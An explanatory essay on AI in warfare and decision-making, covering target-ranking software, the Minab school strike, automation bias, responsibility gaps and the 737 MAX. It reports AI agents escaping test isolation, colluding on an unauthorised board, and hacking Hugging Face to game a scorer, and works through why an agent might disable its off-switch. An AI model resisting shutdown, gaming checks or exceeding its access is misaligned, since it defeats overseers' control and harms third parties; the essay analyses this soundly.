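In February 2026 a dispute over the use of AI in weapons broke out between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, summarises the two positions. Anthropic asked for contract terms that would keep its technology out of fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful. President Trump then tried to bar every federal agency from using Claude. Hegseth also moved to classify Anthropic as a supply chain risk, a label intended for cases in which a foreign adversary might sabotage national security systems. Anthropic responded by suing.

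Since American policy doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, "any lawful use" could include putting Claude in one, if the weapon passed its reviews. The two sides therefore had a real disagreement over whether a supplier may impose a limit that the government has not imposed on itself. Anthropic could argue that a company should be free to refuse uses of its product it considers wrong or unsafe, while the Pentagon could argue that elected governments, not their contractors, should decide how to fight.

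The scope of the limit depends on the definition. The Congressional Research Service uses "full autonomy" for weapons with no human in or on the loop, which would exclude a supervised gun like Phalanx. The directive, however, classes supervised weapons as autonomous. It is also unclear how either definition would apply to a language model used at a headquarters, far from any weapon. According to Just Security, the company Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI systems would plan and carry out multi-step actions. The directive covers weapon systems, but such software might determine much of an attack before any weapon is involved.

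On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Secretary of War, the administration's current title for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon must then review it every year. The aims include keeping up with the technology and ensuring that AI systems respect the chain of command. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* that agencies are also to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

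The 90 days ended on 3 September. Just Security described the update as pending before then, and it isn't clear whether the Pentagon has issued one since. Until it does, the 2023 definitions remain in force.

Hegseth announced the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want it to begin operating by October 2027. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI determining which targets to hit, according to NDTV's *Trump Calls For Military To Accelerate AI Use While Protecting Americans*. He added that humans would have to be confident that the AI would deliver violence only where they intended.

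### Geneva, November 2026

The parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide whether to begin negotiating rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on limiting or preventing machines' ability to kill without human control or accountability. ABC News reports that the parties instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding.

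About 100 countries wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relays an account in the Guardian, adds Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey to the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. It lists Ukraine, China and Iran among those that supported a new protocol or were willing to support one. The division doesn't simply follow alliances or depend on whether a country is at war.

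Some opposing delegates thought that the existing laws of war were sufficient. The United States also argued, in a 2018 paper summarised by the Congressional Research Service, that automated identification and engagement can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. That may be true of some weapons, such as one that can distinguish a military truck from a bus. But a binding rule wouldn't necessarily prevent such improvements, because a treaty could permit software that helps a person aim while forbidding weapons that choose targets on their own.

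Supporters worried about accountability and about weapons becoming too common to regulate. The ICRC, quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, stressed that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable, unlike a bullet with its distinct trajectory. The comparison works well for a Harpy or a mine, whose users don't know what it will meet, but less well for Phalanx, which has a narrow task and very few kinds of object to choose from.

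The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately drawn out the discussions, while the American delegation sought a statement everyone could accept. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks, but Stop Killer Robots called it a watered-down mandate.

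The word "elaborate" has a discouraging precedent. In December 2021 the same convention also failed to agree on negotiations, and settled for a mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures over ten days of meetings in 2022. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for the failure. The new mandate at least has a date and an accord as its goal. Human Rights Watch has long favoured negotiating a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. This would avoid the veto, but the treaty would bind only the countries that joined, and the largest producers of autonomous weapons might stay out.

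The delegates also disagreed about individual steps of an attack. RBC-Ukraine reports that at a session in September, the American and Russian delegations removed from the draft a requirement that a person check each AI-identified military target before a strike. Machines could still have found and identified targets under that requirement.

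## When a person approves a machine's recommendation, who decided?

A great deal of military software produces lists of places or people to attack but does not fire weapons itself. Officers approve or reject the entries. Software that ranks, flags or recommends options for a person to approve is called a decision-support system. It falls outside most definitions of an autonomous weapon, including the one in Directive 3000.09, even if the officers approve every entry.

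### From data to a ranked list

The American armed forces use the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The system combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that these inputs include satellite pictures, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, and that Maven classifies targets, recommends weapons and draws up strike plans.

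Such a system first turns raw data into labelled objects. An image-recognition network might label a shape in a photograph as a missile launcher, with a confidence of 0.6. The software then links the object to existing records of that location, ranks it against other possible targets and places it in a queue for officers to review. Staff used to do much of this by hand. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes a demonstration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who said that people had previously moved detections around in eight or nine separate systems.

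Suppose the software ranks targets by multiplying each one's military value *v*, on a scale of 0 to 10, by the probability *p* that its record describes the site correctly.

| Site | Value if the record is right | Probability that it is right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval compound | 9 | 0.95 | 8.55 |
| Radar station | 8 | 0.90 | 7.20 |
| Fuel depot | 7 | 0.95 | 6.65 |
| Suspected launcher | 10 | 0.60 | 6.00 |

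If there are missiles for two sites on the first day, the compound and the radar station rank highest. But suppose the compound's buildings changed use years ago and nobody updated the record. With a true probability of 0.05, the compound would score 0.45 and rank last. The multiplication is correct in both cases, so an officer can catch the mistake only by questioning the 0.95, and there is little reason to question such a high number.

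To produce this kind of ranking, the software represents several options and compares what each would achieve, which is most of what deciding in the strong sense requires. It resembles a navigation app that picks a route for someone else to drive. Military Times reports that Maven also uses Anthropic's Claude to help rank targets and to draft a legal justification for each strike. An officer may therefore get both a recommendation and the argument for it from the same system.

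Pentagon officials insist that people still decide. Lyngaas quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". In this view, a target list is like a junior officer's memo, which a commander can accept or reject. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues instead that AI "reaches the verdict itself", whereas most earlier technology only supplied information for a human verdict or carried one out.

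Both descriptions can fit the same office, depending on how its staff use the list. Software also influences a choice by determining what people consider. *This Week in Palantalk* (Banner and Backbone, 2026) recounts a 2019 strike at Barisha in Syria, in which Maven picked out a vehicle that the people watching had overlooked, and the commander on the ground ordered the attack. The commander made the decision, but would not have considered that vehicle without the software.

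### Approving and monitoring

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on joint targeting, which is how the American armed forces choose what to fire at. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not published it. Bloomberg's reporters reviewed a copy, and NDTV carried their account. A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions. It anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

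When Bloomberg asked about the change, a Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This doesn't contradict the doctrine, since the official was describing the present and the chapter concerns what might happen in the future. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use. But the official's assurance of a human in the loop covers only "critical" decisions, so its scope depends on who determines which decisions are critical.

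Replacing approval with monitoring changes what happens when a person does nothing. Suppose software produces 100 recommendations an hour and an officer has time to examine 60. If each strike needs approval, the other 40 wait. If the system proceeds unless someone objects, it acts on those 40 even though nobody has examined them. The officer is just as careful in both cases, and an official could truthfully say in either case that a human was overseeing the system.

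### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The conflict research group Airwars identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. Iranian authorities have given higher totals, and Human Rights Watch cites one of at least 175. In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had carried out the strike and that there were reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime.

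The United States had still not acknowledged the strike as of late November, according to Banner and Backbone. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) appeared in October, and officials reportedly planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections. The details below about the software therefore come mainly from unnamed officials, whose accounts nobody can yet check against the Pentagon's report.

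The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and the American targeting database still listed it as a military site. An analyst had noticed changes there and recorded them in 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). But the analyst used a tool that was not connected to the database. Others reviewed the building several more times in the following years, and none corrected the entry.

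The Los Angeles Times reports that before the war, staff at Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the region, entered the Minab site into Maven with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review targets before a launch. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had also begun to review targets routinely, but cuts under Hegseth had reduced Centcom's team of them from ten people to one, and no such specialist looked at the Minab site.

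The officials told reporters that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are accurate, some staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir was not responsible for providing.

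Other sources put less emphasis on the software. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials who blame the people who build target lists. They think the compound had probably been on a list the military compiled over decades, and that software searching public information might well have found the school. Albergotti wrote in March, months before the claim that Maven had recommended the site. Both accounts could be true, since people may have left a false entry in the database and the software may then have moved it quickly to the top of a list that other people approved.

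No published evidence shows that software ordered the strike, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses this point. The retired general David Petraeus told a conference in October that he believed a person had made the decision. He is very probably right, but it would be more useful to know what that person could have noticed.

Having several reviewers helps only if they can catch different mistakes. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains *W* wrong entries, and each of *k* reviewers independently catches a share *c* of those that reach them. The number left is

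$$W(1-c)^k$$

If five reviewers in turn each independently catch half the errors that reach them, one or two of 50 wrong entries would remain. But if all five check the entries against the same database, and the mistakes are in the database, all 50 may get through. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the Minab site's military classification stayed high at every stage.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

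In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported on Lavender, software the Israeli army had allegedly used to mark people in Gaza for attack. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that it rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war.

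One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male, and that he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that speed, one officer working 12 hours a day could check all 37,000 names in about 17 days. The officers also said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and accepted an error rate of about 10%. Checking a target's sex would catch some of those errors, but it would miss every man Lavender had wrongly marked.

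The army denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently to verify that an attack would be lawful. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because the army has not opened the system or its records to inspection. In both accounts a person approved each target, but they differ on whether that person had examined anything.

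The officers also said that the number of targets depended on where the army set the threshold, which was a choice people made. In an invented population of 10,000 men, 500 of them fighters, the software might mark 300 fighters and 50 others at a high threshold, so 14% of those marked would be the wrong people. At a lower threshold it might mark 450 fighters and 950 others, and 68% would be wrong. Whoever lowers the threshold causes hundreds more people to be marked without considering any of them individually. If the officers' account is right, the choice of threshold probably determined more deaths than any individual reviewer's 20-second check.

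### One minute in Kuwait

Crews deferred to military software long before anyone used machine learning for targeting. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries, which shoot down missiles and aircraft, destroyed two friendly planes and killed three airmen. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait fired at a British Tornado returning from a mission. The battery's computer had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

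The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado didn't answer the battery's electronic request for identification, probably because of a fault on the plane. Part of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew couldn't get information about the wider airspace from other units. The American rules for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The crew had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

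A person launched the interceptor, but everything the crew knew about the plane came from the machine, and that information was consistent. If the plane had been an anti-radiation missile, it would have been heading for their radar. Even a more conscientious crew, with the same information and the same minute to decide, probably could have done nothing differently except hold fire and risk being hit.

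On 2 April another Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how a false missile track appeared on the screen and an officer gave the order to ready the launchers. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, although nobody had intended the order as a decision to shoot. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the Patriot's largely automatic operation and recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

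### Experiments on following advice

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to give too much weight to a machine's output. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students run a simulated flight task. Some had only gauges, while others also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid did not report certain events, students who had it responded to only 59% of them, while students without it responded correctly to 97% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and the researchers had told them the gauges were always correct.

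Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested a decision closer to a military strike in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one was marked and choose whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then responded with agreement or disagreement, and participants could reconsider. When it disagreed, they changed their minds about two thirds of the time. The robot's responses were random, and participants' accuracy fell from roughly 70% to 50%. The participants were not soldiers and nobody was in danger, although the researchers had asked them to treat the task as real and most seemed to.

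People don't always defer to machines. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm had done better. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn tried to find out who tends to defer to machines and who tends to distrust them. They surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain.

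Horowitz and Kahn asked respondents to identify whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. Respondents gave a first answer, then in most cases received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice came from a human analyst or an algorithm, and how thoroughly the adviser was said to have been tested. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too heavily, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

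The sample is large and unusually international, but the participants were ordinary adults answering a survey, with no rank, no superior officer and no consequences for being wrong. An experienced officer might do better because of training, or worse because of fatigue and pressure. If the pattern holds in armed forces, a short course on AI could make staff more credulous than no course. These experiments show that a person can follow a machine's advice despite having correct information in plain view and full freedom to reject the advice, but they cannot show how often officers accept wrong targets in a war.

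### What courts have counted as a decision

The EU's Court of Justice had to settle what counts as a "decision" in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had worked out the score, the company gave only a general explanation. It argued that it merely supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

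Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affects them. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that automatically producing a person's credit score is itself such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

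The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court didn't specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as a decision. Nor does the ruling mean that the lender decided nothing, since both companies can have made decisions about the same loan. EU data protection law doesn't govern foreign armies, but applied by analogy, the ruling would undermine the defence that targeting software only informs people, at least in an office that approves nearly everything on the list.

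In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's dismissal of drivers its software had flagged for suspected fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown their role to be much more than symbolic.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. The new wording would also let a company automate a decision that a contract requires even if a person could have made it. It keeps the phrase "based solely on automated processing", so the reasoning in SCHUFA would probably still apply. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal before it becomes law. Britain, which has its own version of the regulation, passed an act in 2025 that treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

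An Australian court considered this question in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest, and had asked the tax office to waive the interest. An officer entered details into a computer system, which generated a letter offering to accept a lump sum of about 839,000 Australian dollars, including interest. He paid, but the tax office later told him that the letter had been a mistake and that he still owed interest.

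The Full Federal Court ruled two to one for the tax office. The majority held that a decision requires a person to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly. The officer had sent the letter but had never considered whether to waive the interest, so there was no decision for Pintarich to rely on.

Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to change as technology changed how decisions are made, sometimes with no human mental input. In his view, the test was whether the tax office, acting through someone with authority, had communicated what any reader would take to be its decision. Otherwise an agency could disown an official letter by showing that nobody had thought about it, and citizens could not know which letters to trust.

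Kerr's worry seems right to me as a matter of fairness to the taxpayer, but the majority noticed something that matters here.

An officer used the system and sent the result without considering the question that the letter answered. Someone who approves a strike without considering whether the site is still a military one is in the same position. On the majority's reasoning, there would be no decision to attack, even though the missile would still hit the site.

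### Is anyone responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that there may be nobody to blame for what a learning machine does. People are normally responsible for a machine's behaviour because they can control and predict it. If a machine keeps changing its behaviour in use, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can fully control or predict it, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible.

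Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined a weapon that chooses its own targets for reasons its makers didn't give it, and that does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers may have warned that it could choose badly, the commander didn't choose the target, and punishing the machine makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to be answerable for each death, and concluded that using such a weapon would be wrong.

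The usual reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing exactly how it will turn out. A driver who sets off with failing brakes can't predict whom the car will hit, but is still to blame if it hits someone. Likewise, a commander answers for releasing a weapon known to be unpredictable, and designers answer for poor testing and for faults they concealed or should have foreseen. A state is also legally responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not anyone can identify a guilty individual.

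This reply works well for cases of careless use, but less well when everyone has tested and supervised the system properly and it still kills the wrong person. There may then be nobody to blame, but the same is true of some accidents that involve no computers. Sparrow would object that a weapon's choice of target is not an accident. The disagreement is about whether the weapon makes that choice in place of the people behind it, which is more plausible for a learning system than for one whose designers fixed each response.

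Minab doesn't fit Matthias's argument very well because, according to the officials, the software did not behave unpredictably. They described small failures that added up: an analyst's note had no effect, reviewers didn't change the database, leaders cut the civilian-harm teams, and staff expected Maven to detect the problem. When that many people are involved, it can be unclear who is responsible, even without a learning machine.

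Insisting that a commander is always responsible also risks blaming someone for a system over which they had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the nearest human operator a "moral crumple zone" when this happens. The Patriot crew could easily have ended up in that position. Before a war begins, an army can name the person who will answer for a strike, but that doesn't give the person any means of judging the target.

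### What approval requires

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was close, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

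He was right about that, even though he relied on other people's mistaken reports. He knew the ground and the soldiers who were reporting, and he could have asked them for more information or told them to hold fire. Ramos thinks software that flags contradictions might have helped him, but opposes letting it make the decision.

Officers who approve a target list may have none of those advantages. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covers a hearing in Washington in September 2026. Witnesses there warned that a person's approval doesn't by itself show control, because the person may lack the information, time or ability to challenge the machine.

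The reviewer needs some information that could show the recommendation to be wrong, and it has to come from outside the record that produced the recommendation. For Minab, comparing a satellite picture from 2013 with a recent one would have been enough, and a web search might have been too. It would also help to know how often the software is wrong about that kind of site. Since the strike, Palantir has reportedly added functions to Maven that look for reasons to disqualify a target. These could catch many errors, as long as reviewers don't treat the absence of a warning as proof that the site is military.

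The time a reviewer needs depends on the target. If ten reviewers working 12 hours a day have three days for 1,000 targets, they can spend just under 22 minutes on each. That may be plenty for a radar on a remote hill, but not for a walled compound on the edge of a town. A commander who wants more targets in the same three days has to find more reviewers or accept a weaker check.

The reviewer also needs the power to refuse without first having to prove that the target is civilian. European data protection authorities give similar guidance for civilian decisions, calling for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the result and who considers all the relevant data. Under the EU's AI Act, which doesn't apply to military systems, human overseers of high-risk systems should be able to disregard or reverse an output. But a formal right to refuse may have little effect if superiors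 expect a certain number of targets by morning.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are approving targets without checking them, since the list might be accurate. Armed forces could test this by planting known errors in exercises, much as airport security services insert images of weapons into X-ray scans. Suppose a reviewer approves all of 20 planted errors. A reviewer who catches at least 14% of such errors would do that less than 5% of the time. The reviewer's signature would still identify someone to hold responsible, even though the list would have determined what was hit.

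## Does a system have to be an agent to be dangerous?

A system doesn't have to be an agent to be dangerous. A landmine can kill, though hardly anyone calls it an agent, and software that ranks targets can help destroy a school without firing anything itself. It is harder to say whether agency adds to the danger. Many AI safety researchers think a system that models the world and compares options is a greater risk than one that doesn't, even if both have the same sensors and control the same machinery.

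### Reasons to expect more danger from agents

An engineer can list everything the fixed fuel rule will ever do, because it can only add or remove fuel. A system that builds plans out of smaller actions has too many possible plans for anyone to list. With 20 basic actions and plans ten steps long, it can choose from about 10 trillion plans. The one it picks may reach the goal by means its designers never thought of and would have forbidden.

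Planning also makes safeguards less reliable. When the fuel loop reaches its 25% limit, it stays there. A planner picks the best plan the limit still allows, so blocking one harmful plan may only lead it to choose another.

An agent may also have reasons to avoid correction. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system with almost any goal would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, since both help with most goals. Suppose a system values finishing its task at 10 and not finishing at 0, and there is a 30% chance that an operator will switch it off before it finishes. Leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 7. If disabling the switch always works but takes effort that lowers utility by 1, doing so has an expected utility of 9. The system would disable the switch because that option has the higher expected utility, and it would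 not need anything like a fear of being switched off.

This follows only if the system's model includes the switch, its available actions include disabling it, and its utilities leave out what the operator wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, showed that a machine unsure of its own goal can do better by staying correctable. Suppose it thinks an action is worth +10 to people with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting regardless is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Deferring to an operator who knows the true value is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the operator would stop the action if it were harmful. The advantage disappears if the machine is certain the action is good, or if the operator's judgment is poor. With an operator no better than a coin toss, deferring is worth 0.5, less than acting regardless.

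An agent can have a reason to resist correction, depending on its goal and beliefs. A fixed controller may be hard to stop, but never because it has worked out how to avoid being stopped. When it fails, an engineer can usually derive the failure from its rule, as with the engine that kept adding fuel because its oxygen sensor was stuck.

### What the system can affect

One can also argue that the harm a system does depends mainly on what its outputs control. If the program in a living-room thermostat ran the cooling pumps of a chemical plant, one wrong reading could kill people.

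In August 2012, a software error cost the American trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had copied new software to only seven of the firm's eight servers, and an obsolete routine on the eighth kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones had gone through. Staff at first made the problem worse by removing the new software from the other seven. The routine did not make forecasts or prefer one outcome to another, but it could do this much damage because it traded quickly and with the firm's money.

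*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, and that systems far below superintelligence can cause this. By this definition, Knight's managers lost control of their trading, although nothing else took control of it.

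### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that American regulators certified in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, and at steep angles they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing loses lift. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time.

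In outline, the original rule was:

```
if flaps are up, autopilot is off and measured_angle is too high:
    move the stabiliser nose-down by a fixed amount
if the pilot uses the trim switch and then releases it:
    wait 5 seconds and apply the rule again
```

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots used the trim switches on their control columns to bring it back up. The sensor still read too high, so five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

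According to the FAA (2020), the American aviation regulator, each MCAS command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, whatever its current position. The movements could therefore add up. If each activation moved the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilots reversed only 2 degrees each time before letting go, it would be 4 degrees out of position after eight activations, and pulling back on the control column might no longer raise the nose. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

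On 10 March 2019, a false reading set off the same sequence on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. Its crew did cut the power to the stabiliser motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel. They appear from the flight data to have restored the power, and MCAS activated again. The Columbian, an American newspaper, citing the interim investigation, reports that the pilots pulled with up to 180 pounds of force during this last activation, and that shortly before impact the plane was descending at 575 miles an hour with its nose 40 degrees down. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll of the two crashes to 346.

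### What the investigators found

Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors to the Lion Air crash, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*. One was that MCAS depended on a single sensor. Another was that the flight and maintenance log lacked information about problems on the previous flight.

On that flight, the same aircraft had pushed its nose down in the same way. The crew, who had a third pilot in the cockpit, used the cut-out switches for the stabiliser motor and landed safely. After the first crash, the FAA concluded that an average crew could diagnose the fault and handle it with existing procedures. That conclusion was optimistic, because only two crews had faced the fault and one of them had crashed.

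Boeing had also expected too much of pilots. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the company, following FAA guidance, assumed pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer. They were dealing with several warnings at once, and their manual didn't describe MCAS. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

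The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and very poor oversight by the FAA. Democratic staff wrote the report, but it also records that Boeing and the FAA suggested the certification had complied with the rules. If they were right, the rules allowed the design.

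The flight-tracking company Flightradar24 explains that Ethiopia's final report named only MCAS as the probable cause of the second crash. American and French investigators took the unusual step of publishing their own comments. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), they accepted Boeing's part in the crash but thought pilot error had also contributed critically.

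### Would it help to call MCAS an agent?

One can say that MCAS falsely believed the nose was rising too far and wanted to stop it. McCarthy might have approved of this description, because it helps a mechanic trace the false belief to the sensor. But it predicts the rest of MCAS's behaviour badly. A person with that goal and belief would surely have doubted the reading once the aircraft was diving towards the sea. The rule MCAS followed predicts what happened, including the five-second pauses.

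The MCAS rule was easy to understand, yet Boeing's engineers misjudged its effects despite having years to study it. Being able to trace how a fixed controller fails is a real advantage, but it prevents a crash only if someone traces the failure beforehand. For MCAS, that meant examining how the rule would work in combination with a faulty sensor and a busy crew.

The repairs limited the damage a false reading could do, without making MCAS any more or less of an agent. The system now compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and never moves the stabiliser so far that the pilots can't control the aircraft with the column.

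A system with more of an agent's abilities might have saved both aircraft by predicting where the nose-down commands would lead and rejecting them. But it would be dangerous if its predictions were wrong. MCAS couldn't interfere with the cut-out switches, so the crew on the earlier Lion Air flight could use them to stop it. If a planner had predicted a stall with certainty and been able to lock the switches, locking them would have served its goal of preventing the stall.

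### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were copies of the models running with tools, and intended to isolate them from each other and from the internet. Many got around both restrictions and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

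OpenAI allowed three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, to examine what had happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Nearly all were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release.

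The trouble seems to have started with impossible tasks. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs couldn't be broken in the way the instructions required, which they hadn't intended. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They soon worked out the answers but believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had found them.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that this concern led to the attack. The agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the break-in gained them nothing. They could have submitted the answers they already had.

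The agents coordinated extensively but unevenly. Some handed out work to dozens of others, and the group developed conventions for claiming tasks, pausing and objecting. One agent that was running low on its budget passed its notes to another with the same task and more time. Some ran experiments that might ruin their own chances but would give the others information. They also got in each other's way, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one complaining that others had ignored its requests to pause.

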